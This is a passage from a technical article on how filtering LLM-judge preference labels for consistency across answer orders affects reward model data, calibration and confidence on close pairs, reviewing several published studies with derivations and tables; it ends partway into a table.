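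A developer could try the same thing by letting the judge reason for longer about the pairs that flipped. Suppose 20 of the 40 discarded pairs now get the same verdict in both orders, and 5 of those verdicts favour the longer answer. The range for all 100 pairs narrows to between 50% and 70%, which rules out the original figure of 75%. The method is valid only if longer reasoning reduces the effect of order without changing the judge's preferences. Switching to a different judge would be harder to interpret, because the new judge might have different preferences.

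### What a flip might mean

These calculations assume that there is a preference behind every flip, but some flips may not have one. Goldin and Reck associate this view with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, and under it their analysis would end with the consistent choosers. In the example, 75% would be the right figure for all the pairs on which the judge has a preference, and the discarded labels would contain no information about which answer is better. But discarding them removes the evidence that the judge was indifferent, so the reward model can't learn to score those answers equally.

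If a preference exists but the frame hides it, discarding the pair loses information about which answer is better. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (2018), Goldin and Reck consider people who are unsure how much is at stake. Such a person might examine the options carefully under one default and accept the other default without thinking. The careful choice reveals a real preference, but an observer who sees only the two choices can't tell which was the careful one. Similarly, an LLM judge might notice a factual error when the faulty answer comes first and miss it when that answer comes second, so discarding both verdicts would throw away the correct one.

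A flip can also come from a difference between people, when one annotator sees A first and another sees B first. On the sleep question, one may want a quick answer and the other a full plan, and each might give the same verdict in either order. The most accurate label for such a pair would record that opinion is divided, but the filter deletes the pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues separate differences in taste from differences in how people understand the task. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions could resolve that disagreement, but testing each annotator for consistency would not reveal it, because each could apply their own interpretation consistently.

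The same study tried to sort real cases of inconsistency by cause. It used PRISM, a data set of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers, on a scale of up to 100. The 44 repeat ratings mentioned earlier come from PRISM.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no real preference. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 cases (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model ratings of 87 and 54 at different times. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes in carrying out the task, such as giving 47 to an answer that just repeated the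 prompt. The last case looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, interpreting constructed preferences with caution, fixing the task when it causes mistakes, and keeping genuine preferences. A constructed preference can still be useful for training, because someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference. A consistency filter treats these cases alike, so it would discard many of the weak preferences along with the non-attitudes.

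How much is lost by discarding labels also seems to depend on the subject. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight involving factual questions. None of the 18 cases about matters of opinion, contested values or creative and practical tasks was a non-attitude. This pattern partly results from the method, because the researchers considered the type of content when deciding whether a real preference was plausible.

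PRISM's ratings are also an imperfect guide to flips in preference pairs. Each score applied to a single answer, and the study did not deliberately change the presentation between ratings. An annotator who became stricter over time would give both answers in a pair lower scores without changing which one scored higher.

PluriHarms provides more direct evidence that consistency and preference can be related in AI training data. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. In Goldin and Reck's terms, the covariance between consistency and preference was not zero, so the remaining annotators' ratings did not represent those of the annotators who were removed.

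Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency indirectly, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully distinguished mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme would therefore count as inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

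## What filtering does to a reward model's confidence on close pairs

A reward model's confidence in a comparison depends on the gap between its two scores. A consistency filter can distort that gap in two ways. It leaves fewer close pairs to learn from, which makes the gaps on such pairs less precise. It also raises the share of labels that match the judge's preferred answer, which makes the gaps too large. Only the first effect comes from the tilt toward easy comparisons. The second comes from requiring two verdicts to agree, and it would happen even if every pair had the same margin.

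### Selection that ignores the labels

Suppose a developer measured the margin independently, such as with human ratings, and kept the share of pairs at each margin that the retention formula gives. With a position pull of 1, that would keep 393 of every 1,000 pairs at margin 0. Because this selection doesn't use the judge's verdicts, if the judge picks the favoured answer in 73% of all pairs at margin 1, it also picks it in 73% of the pairs kept at that margin.

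A reward model that can represent the true margins would therefore learn the same scores, on average, as it would from the full data, but the scores for close pairs would be noisier. At margin 0, the standard error of the observed 50% rate is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 2.5 points with 393.

The mix of pairs matters for real reward models because they can't represent every margin exactly. Suppose doubling an answer's length raises the judge's score by one point, but doubling it three times raises the score by only two. A reward model that gives equal credit for each doubling can't fit both values. If it were trained only on the large differences, it would give two-thirds of a point per doubling. For a pair that differs by one doubling, it would then predict that the judge prefers the longer answer 66% of the time, when the actual rate is 73%. Leaving out the close pairs therefore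 makes this reward model underconfident on them. If each doubling added more than the last, the model would be overconfident instead, so the tilt in margins alone doesn't predict overconfidence.

### Selection on agreement

A consistency filter uses the verdicts themselves to decide which pairs to keep. The retention formula adds the probability that both verdicts name A to the probability that both name B. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of label A among kept pairs. Because σ(*x*) divided by 1 − σ(*x*) equals *e* to the power *x*, these odds are

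$$\frac{\sigma(m+b)\,\sigma(m-b)}{\left[1-\sigma(m+b)\right]\left[1-\sigma(m-b)\right]} = e^{m+b}\,e^{m-b} = e^{2m}$$

The position pull cancels, so the log-odds of a kept label are 2*m* for any value of *b*. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these labels learns score gaps twice as large as the margins.

The extra confidence arises because filtering removes a larger share of the verdicts for the less favoured answer. Of 1,000 pairs at margin 1, a judge without position bias picks the favoured answer first in about 731 and the other answer in 269. A verdict survives only if the judge repeats it on a second pass. The judge repeats 73% of the verdicts for the favoured answer, leaving 534, but only 27% of those for the other answer, leaving 72. The favoured answer therefore has 534 of the 606 remaining labels, or 88%.

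The table compares the share of labels that name the favoured answer before and after filtering. The last column assumes six frames, three in each order, and no other bias from the wording.

| Margin | One verdict, no position pull | One verdict, random order, *b* = 1 | Kept labels, two orders | Kept labels, six frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 73% | 95% |
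| 1 | 73% | 69% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

With two orders, the reward model's overconfidence peaks at a margin of about 1 rather than on the closest pairs. At that margin the reward model predicts 88%, while the judge's rate is 73%. At a margin of exactly zero there is no overconfidence, because doubling zero changes nothing. By a margin of 3, both figures are near 100% and the difference hardly matters.

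Position bias also distorts unfiltered labels, but in the opposite direction. If a developer collects one verdict per pair in a random order, position decides some of the labels and pulls the favoured answer's win rate towards one half. With a strong bias (*b* = 3), the favoured answer wins only 55% of single verdicts at margin 1. It wins 88% of the kept labels, whatever the value of *b*. Filtering removes the pull towards one half, but it raises the win rate above the judge's underlying 73%.

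The usual check on held-out data won't reveal the overconfidence if the developer filtered the held-out pairs in the same way. The filtering doubles the log-odds of their labels too, so the reward model's predictions will match them.

### How far the doubling holds

The derivation treats the two verdicts as independent draws. This is doubtful for modern judges, many of which give nearly the same verdict every time on an identical prompt. In that case, the effect of filtering on the reward model's confidence depends on how much of the judge's reasoning the reward model can reproduce.

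If the judge has no randomness and the reward model can recover the margin completely, the kept labels are perfectly separable, meaning that some set of scores ranks the chosen answer higher in every pair. Doubling those scores always lowers the loss. For example, increasing the gap on a pair from 3 to 6 reduces its loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. Only regularisation limits the scale, through either an explicit penalty on large weights or early stopping. The unfiltered data would have included pairs inside the band where position decides the label. Those labels would have been split evenly between the two answers, so large gaps on those pairs would have raised the loss.

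The effect is milder if the judge's verdicts depend on something the reward model can't detect, such as a stable preference for certain turns of phrase. Two pairs that look the same to the reward model can then get different labels, but each pair gets the same label on every repetition. Suppose these preferences shift each pair's margin by an amount drawn from the logistic distribution, which reproduces the 73% rate at margin 1. Without a position pull, no verdicts flip, so the filter removes nothing and the rate stays at 73%. With a pull of 1, the kept labels favour the answer 81% of the time, and the rate approaches 88% as the pull grows. The log-odds of kept labels therefore lie between *m* and 2*m*.

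The factor of two is best treated as a reference point. Hidden quirks in the judge reduce it, but it grows without limit if the judge is repeatable and the reward model can fully learn the judge's margin. No published measurement shows what the factor is for actual reward models.

### Fine distinctions

Suppose that a clearer opening sentence adds 0.2 points to the judge's score for an answer. Between two answers that are otherwise equal, the judge picks the clearer one 55% of the time instead of 50%. If that answer is already ahead by three points for other reasons, the clearer opening raises its win rate from 95.3% to 96.1%, which is much harder to detect.

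Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which determines how precisely a given number of observations can estimate an unknown weight. In a Bradley-Terry model, one pair's information about a minor feature is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the label. This is 0.25 at margin 0 and 0.045 at margin 3, so a pair at margin 0 gives about 5.5 times as much information as a pair at margin 3. Filtering changes *p* to σ(2*m*), where *m* is the margin. The value at margin 0 stays at 0.25, but the value at margin 3 drops to 0.0025, so a surviving pair at margin 0 gives about 100 times as much information as a surviving pair at margin 3.

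The reward model then learns fine distinctions from a small part of the data. For example, with equal numbers of pairs at margins 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a judge without position bias, the pairs at margin 0 are 25% of the data before filtering and supply 42% of the information. After filtering, they are 18% of the data and supply 61% of the information. The pairs at margin 3 are now the largest group, at 32% of the data, but supply 1% of the information.

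The flips discarded at margin 0 held little of the lost information, because a flip between two equally good answers is one vote each way and barely helps to determine what a clear opening is worth. Compared with training on both verdicts for every pair, filtering loses none of the information at margin 0 and 90% of it at margin 3, assuming the developer knows that filtering doubles the log-odds. At margin 3 a flip is rare and is good evidence that the gap is smaller than the other labels suggest, so discarding it removes evidence that would have limited the estimated gaps.

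A strong position pull reduces information about fine distinctions. With *b* = 3, only 90 of every 1,000 pairs at margin 0 survive, compared with 500 when there is no pull. But the filter does not cause this loss, because position had already determined most of the missing labels.

### Two standards of calibration

Whether doubled log-odds are a fault depends on what the probabilities are supposed to predict. One possible target is the verdict that the same judge, or another person from the same group of annotators, would give next time. By this standard, predicting 73% where the judge's rate is 62% is an error. On the sleep question, reasonable people disagree about whether a sentence or a page is the better answer, and the developer would want the score gap to reflect that spread of opinion.

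If the reward model is instead meant to predict which answer is truly better, the added confidence is an improvement. When the judge is right 73% of the time and its errors are independent, two matching verdicts are right 88% of the time, so the 88% confidence that the reward model learns from the filtered labels is justified. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes an annotator's ability as a number β that multiplies the score difference inside the logistic function, so that β = 0 gives random labels. In those terms, filtering makes the kept labels look as if they came from an annotator with twice the ability.

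That gain disappears when the judge makes the same mistake in both orders. If length gives the worse answer a two-point lead with the judge, the judge picks that answer in 88% of single verdicts and in 98% of the labels the filter keeps. Filtering has then made the labels less accurate. The case for sharper odds is therefore good in subjects where the judge's errors are mostly random, and poor where they come from a shared taste for length or polish.

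The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the difference between confidence and observed frequency:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\,\mathrm{frequency}_k - \mathrm{confidence}_k\,\right|$$

Here *n*ₖ of the *n* predictions fall in bin *k*. For the four-margin mix, a reward model with exactly doubled gaps has an ECE of 7.4 percentage points against fresh labels from a judge without position bias, but zero against labels that have passed the same filter.

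Published tests differ in their choice of target. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains LLM judges to match a distribution of preferences, the fresh-label target. It found that a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, worked better than one based on the logarithm, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Brier reward favours accurate probabilities only if the labels occur at their natural rate. The same judge would learn the inflated rate if it were trained on labels that had passed a consistency filter.

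*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the other target, comparing predictions on the benchmark RewardBench with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The ECE was 26.72% for the untuned Qwen-2.5-32B and 10.62% and 5.18% for two reward models built with the paper's method. Accuracy rose from 69.56% to 81.04% and 90.90%. These figures don't show how the models treat close calls, because every pair in the test has a verified winner and 50% is therefore never the right answer.

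The newer benchmark RewardBench 2 has a category called Ties, for prompts with several correct answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on that benchmark but left out Ties because its method needs exactly four answers with one best. Its results therefore exclude the prompts most similar to close pairs.

### Reward models on disputed pairs

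*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about confidence on contested comparisons. It used two data sets with several annotators per pair, and counted a pair as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, 39% were diverging, compared with 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2.

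Most of these disagreements looked like differences of taste. In the samples Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, preferences about the level of detail contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Individual annotators may therefore have strong preferences on a diverging pair even when the margin for the group is near zero. For example, one may strongly prefer the short answer and another the long one.

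They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each data set, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to whichever answer it scored higher. Agreed preferences are held-out pairs in which no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and agreed ties are pairs that most annotators called a tie.

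| Data set | Training labels | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority label | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MultiPref | All labels | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority label | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2 | All labels | 0.72 | 0.63 |

A majority vote sharpens labels much as a consistency filter does. If each of three annotators independently prefers an answer with probability 0.73, the majority prefers it with probability 0.82. The reward models' predictions shifted in the direction the 2*m* derivation suggests. On MultiPref, switching from all labels to majority labels roughly doubled the log-odds of the average prediction, for both agreed preferences and ties. On HelpSteer2, the log-odds increased by about 16% for preferences and 33% for ties. The comparison isn't clean, because training on all labels also uses several times as many examples, and no pair was dropped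 for being inconsistent.

On diverging pairs, the reward models were about as decisive as on pairs where the annotators agreed. The study also trained a model to predict the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2 directly. With majority labels, its average score gap was 1.57 points on agreed preferences and 0.86 on agreed ties. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the subset where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which is closer to the gap for agreed preferences than to the gap for agreed ties.

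Zhang and colleagues found this decisiveness even in reward models trained on every annotator's label, which is evidence against blaming overconfidence on filtering alone. The training data included disputed pairs with conflicting labels, and a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model should have learned small gaps from them. Apparently, new pairs of the same kind were hard to recognise. Keeping contested pairs in the data is therefore not enough to prevent a reward model from being overconfident on such pairs.

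The public release of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their work. They also tested two large reward models trained partly on HelpSteer2. One of these, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the higher-scored answer an average probability of 0.84 on agreed preferences in MultiPref and 0.76 on agreed ties. Both figures are higher than those in the table, but the model is also several times larger and had other training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving out the high-disagreement pairs.

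An LLM judge comparing the same answers was no better at detecting disagreement among annotators. On MultiPref, it declared a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a preference. If those verdicts also stay the same when the answers are swapped, a consistency filter will keep the disputed pairs and label them as if everyone agreed. The filter responds to the judge's own instability, which may not reflect disagreement among people.

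### Scores with a spread

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose the Mean-Var model, which predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each answer, with a mean and a variance. The difference between two answers' rewards is then also normally distributed, and they divide that distribution into regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share in each region as close as possible to the annotators' labels.

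Two pairs with the same average difference between their answers can get very different predictions. If the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts a tie about 90% of the time. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, it predicts a tie only 20% of the time and a significant preference 45% of the time, split evenly between the two answers. A single score would be the same in both cases, so it would not show whether a group is indifferent or divided.

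The study tested how well reward models could separate pairs with significantly diverging preferences from pairs with high agreement. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, where 0.5 is chance. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49 when a smaller gap between the two responses' scores was treated as greater uncertainty. On MultiPref, the Mean-Var model scored 0.615, about 0.16 above the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, it scored 0.582, and a related model that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings scored 0.648.

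The Mean-Var model did this without losing accuracy. It picked the preferred answer 66.4% of the time on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for the Bradley-Terry models. Its AUROC of about 0.6 is still weak, so it would miss many disputed pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used the rating-distribution model to search WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, for prompts that divide opinion. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying with a request and refusing it, and the judge preferred the complying answer in all 21. They recommend removing such prompts from benchmarks of general ability. Removing them from training data would take away examples of disagreement that a reward model of this kind needs in order to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues did not train any model on consistency-filtered pairs.

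### Adding noise instead of removing it

The earlier *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) added label errors instead of filtering the data. It trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, small even then, on four public data sets after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. With 30% of the pairs swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy.

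Adding noise changed the reward models' confidence far more than their accuracy. As the noise grew, the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. For UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% noise.

Reversing labels at random has the opposite effect to filtering. Reversing 30% of them turns a 95% preference into 68% and a 62% preference into 55%, so the fitted gaps shrink while the better answer usually stays ahead. Shrinking the gaps improved calibration, so the original reward models must have been overconfident by RewardBench's standard. A filter that enlarges the gaps would probably make the calibration of such models worse.

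That inference has two weaknesses. Shen and colleagues added noise evenly to easy and close pairs, while a consistency filter removes verdicts mostly from close ones. They also point out that a trivial predictor can reach an ECE of zero by always giving the average label. Their own reward model would have been nearly calibrated but useless at 50% noise, so a lower ECE does not necessarily mean a better reward model.

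The same paper describes a pitfall in measuring calibration on preference pairs. If the confidence is always the probability of the chosen answer, every prediction above 0.5 is correct by definition, and only a model that predicts 0 or 1 can appear calibrated. Earlier work avoided this by using the larger of the two answers' probabilities. Shen and colleagues instead entered each pair twice, once in each order, and compared the predicted probability that the first answer wins with how often it did. Both methods give the same overall ECE, but theirs covers confidence levels from 0 to 1 instead of only those above 0.5.

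### Accuracy at different levels of confidence

Two works from 2026 report how model accuracy varies with confidence. Neither tested a consistency filter, but both use the score gap or a similar measure to decide which predictions to trust, and filtering could make that measure less reliable.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an LLM judge that answers with a single token, A or B, and measures its confidence as the absolute log-odds between the two tokens. On three training sets covering general preferences, code and mathematics, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, and most errors occurred where confidence was low. CAMEL accepts the first verdict if the absolute log-odds are at least 5 (a probability of 99.3%) and otherwise has the model reconsider in writing before it decides.

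Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 76.8% when the model gave only quick verdicts, 81.1% when it reconsidered the doubtful pairs, and 82.9% when it reconsidered every pair. On RM-Bench, one of the three, reconsidering every pair corrected 1,233 more verdicts than it made wrong. Many comparisons that look close at first therefore have an answer that the model can find with more thought, and a filter based on quick verdicts would discard some of them as noise.

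A steady rise in accuracy with confidence doesn't show that the confidence is calibrated. If every log-odds value doubled, the order of the pairs and the shape of the curve would stay the same. But a threshold of 5 would then accept pairs whose original log-odds were only 2.5, a probability of 92%, and fewer doubtful pairs would get a second look. In CAMEL's own training, the model's confidence in its quick verdicts fell instead, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be more conservative.

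In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without preference pairs. They used conversations between users and chatbots, and had a language model grade each user's next message for satisfaction with the previous answer, from outright rejection to explicit thanks. After searching for hidden approval, they discarded the messages that were still neutral or ambiguous, which left 186,000 examples. About 82% of follow-up messages in an initial sample were neutral, though most of those were new requests.

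On RM-Bench's normal difficulty level, the resulting reward model had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. It was right 87% of the time on the half of its predictions with the widest score gaps. Its overall accuracy was 77% to 78%, depending on model size, which implies that it was right roughly 67% to 70% of the time on the other half.

These results don't establish that discarding ambiguous feedback leaves calibration unharmed, because Peng and colleagues rescaled the score gaps before computing the ECE and trained no comparison version with the ambiguous messages left in. They used Platt scaling, which fits a curve, here on half of the test data, that multiplies each gap by a constant, adds another constant and converts the result to a probability. This would completely cancel a doubling of all the gaps. The results therefore show that a reward model's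 gaps contain usable information about its errors, which rescaling can recover, but not whether the raw gaps were the right size.

### What the builders of filters checked

The papers that applied an agreement filter tested it for properties other than confidence on close pairs. *CriterAlign* removed the criterion verdicts that changed with the order of the programs, then took the majority of the remaining verdicts for each pair. The first program was then preferred 0.9 percentage points less often than the second, compared with 1.6 points more often in the human labels, so the position bias was largely gone. A filter that doubled the log-odds of every label would also pass this test, because it treats both positions alike.

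*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared its labels with human judgements. Its later filtering stage also reversed labels that contradicted both of its reward models' predictions. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, compared with 69% and 57% when an older reward model did the filtering. This is good evidence that the filter improved the labels. But the comparison only measures which answer wins, so its result would be the same whether a reward model was 86% or 99% confident on those pairs.

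## Training experiments that select pairs by quality gap or label agreement

No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on pairs that passed a both-orders filter with one trained on the same pool unfiltered. The closest experiments select pairs by explicit margin (the score gap that an outside reward model or rater assigns to a pair) or by agreement among several labellers. They show how removing close pairs affects the trained model, but they usually remove far more of these pairs than a consistency filter does.

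### Training on the widest gaps

Earlier studies disagreed about whether easy or hard pairs make better training data. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to resolve this using an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. They compared easier and harder pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Easier pairs gave better results for all three, especially with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on the full set.

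If that holds generally, a consistency filter should do little harm by the usual measures. In the worked example with *b* = 1, filtering cut the share of pairs with zero margin from 25% to 16%, a far smaller change than keeping only the easiest fifth would make.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that training on the hardest examples gave the largest gains, up to 47%. This does not directly contradict the GRPO result, because the paper measured how hard each prompt was for the base model, not how far apart two answers were in quality. A hard mathematics problem can produce one correct answer and one wrong one, which make an easy pair to compare.

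*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback, a public data set in which an LLM rates the answers, into three parts by the gap between the ratings, and ran ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on wider gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They also had lower loss and higher accuracy during training, but this is weaker evidence because easy pairs are easier to fit. Other studies define difficulty by the model being trained. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) uses the model's loss, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the model's own preference gap.

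### An error formula for large, uniform gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer a mathematical reason to prefer wide gaps. Suppose a reward model scores the better answer *d* points higher, and judges would choose that answer with probability *p*. If many judges labelled the pair, its average loss would be

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

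Most data sets contain only one label per pair, so training uses −log σ(*d*) instead. The two losses differ by (1 − *p*)*d*. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the data and arrive at

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \left(\mathbb{E}[p] - 1\right)^2\right] \times \mathbb{E}\left[d^2\right]$$

The first factor shrinks when *p* is high on average and varies little, and they conclude that large, uniform gaps reduce the error.

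The formula doesn't support that conclusion for the closest pairs. It replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is valid only if (1 − *p*)² and *d*² are uncorrelated. In the Bradley-Terry model, *p* = σ(*d*), so they are closely related. Without that step, the difference for a single pair is *d*(1 − σ(*d*)). This is zero when *d* = 0, because the loss is then 0.69 whichever answer is labeled better. It rises to 0.28 at a gap of about 1.3 and falls to 0.14 at a gap of 3. Wide gaps therefore have smaller errors than moderate ones, but the closest pairs have the smallest.

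The experiments used HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on all the pairs set aside for reward modelling, ranked the pairs by the absolute gap between the model's scores for the two answers, and retrained on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. For comparison, they trained on random subsets of the same sizes.

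They also had GPT-4 label 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps and on over 50% in the fifth with the largest. Requiring 12 matching verdicts would therefore tilt this data toward wide gaps, though less than the simple judge model predicts. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label 83% of the time in the widest fifth and less than half the time in the narrowest. Many HH-RLHF labels on close pairs are apparently little better than chance, so dropping those pairs may help as much by removing bad labels as by widening the margins.

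Lin and colleagues then trained some policies against the reward models and others with DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with the human-preferred answers in the test data.

| Policy | Win rate before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset | Share of pairs in the wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
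| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B with DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The wide-gap subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 11 points. Comparisons with the full data are less reliable, because each subset's score is the best result from several subset sizes, while the full data has only one result. For Mistral-7B, even training on a random 60% of the pairs beat training on all of them by 4.5 points.

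The gains generally shrank when the filter kept 40% of pairs instead of 60%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had then learned an oversimplified preference. A tilt toward easy pairs might cause that kind of harm, but they did not test this explanation, and having less data could also have lowered performance.

The average probability that the Llama-2 reward models gave to the chosen answer, which the paper calls calibrated accuracy, rose as the models were trained on fewer, wider-gap pairs. Their actual accuracy stayed about the same as that of models trained on random subsets.

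Calibrated accuracy does not test calibration, despite its name, because it can rise when a model becomes overconfident. A reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly and always scores the two responses one point apart has a calibrated accuracy of 59%. Doubling every gap raises that to 65% without changing any ranking, but it also raises the model's confidence from 73%, close to its true accuracy, to 88%. The result therefore shows that selecting wide gaps made the reward models more confident without making them more accurate. This resembles the inflated confidence that the retention formula predicts for consistency filtering.

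### Requiring a wide gap from every source

Inflating the fitted gaps may help if other errors have made them too small. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that random labelling errors pull the fitted gaps toward zero. If a developer keeps only pairs with a large measured margin, the remaining errors will more often favour the chosen answer, which pushes the fitted gaps back up. The two effects may not cancel out, and Deng and colleagues also call for regularisation or early stopping to limit the gaps.

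Their selection method, BeeS, looks for pairs with a wide margin according to several sources at once:

1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data.
2. Measure each pair's margin with an outside reward model, and again with the small model by comparing its probabilities before and after training.
3. Convert each margin to a number between 0 and 1, with cut-offs at both ends, and treat it as the probability that the label is right.
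4. Combine the probabilities and keep the highest-scoring pairs.

With two sources that give probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the combined probability is

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two sources at 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.99, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give 0.69. If either source gives the pair the lowest score on its scale, the combined probability is zero, even if the other gives 0.99. Any single source can therefore rule out a pair, much as any single frame can in a consistency filter.

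Deng and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and variants of it. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on this subset scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on all the pairs. When the model generated new answers during training, using 25% of the new pairs gave about 3 points more than using all of them.

The margins from the outside reward model and the small DPO model were only weakly correlated, and some pairs had a strongly positive margin under one and a strongly negative margin under the other. Even two outside reward models with similar benchmark scores often gave conflicting margins, and a pair with the widest possible gap under one could be ambiguous under the other. Filtering by one judge's verdicts therefore reduces the number of pairs that are close for that judge, but leaves many that would be difficult for a second judge.

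### Gaps that are too wide

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the pairs with the widest gaps gave the worst results. The researchers collected answers from 17 open models and scored each from 0 to 9 with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on three groups of pairs of about the same size: those with a gap of 1, those with a gap of 2 or 3, and those with a gap of at least 4. Averaged over the benchmarks, training on the middle group gave a score 1.29 points higher than training on the narrow group and 5.42 points higher than training on the wide group. The narrow group therefore beat the wide group by about 4 points, the opposite of what Wibisono and colleagues found.

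Answer quality may explain part of the conflict. On a scale that stops at 9, a gap of 4 or more means the rejected answer scored 5 or less, while both answers in a narrow pair can be excellent. He et al. tested quality separately, keeping the mix of gaps the same. Training on pairs whose better answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less. When they added their recommendations one at a time, choosing moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, compared with 1.36 for choosing high-scoring answers.

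Another of their results is more worrying for consistency filtering. They scored five answers to each prompt and found that prompts whose answers had similar scores made the best training data. Training on these prompts gave results 3.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 points higher on ArenaHard, a harder set of user questions, than training on prompts whose answers had more varied scores. Pairs drawn from the similar-score prompts tend to have small margins, so a consistency filter would probably remove a larger share of them than of other pairs.

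Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, separated the gap from the quality of the answers more systematically. They generated 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations (SD) above and below it. They built a data set from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each, producing 84 policies. The table gives some of the results for two of the models, as length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

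| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
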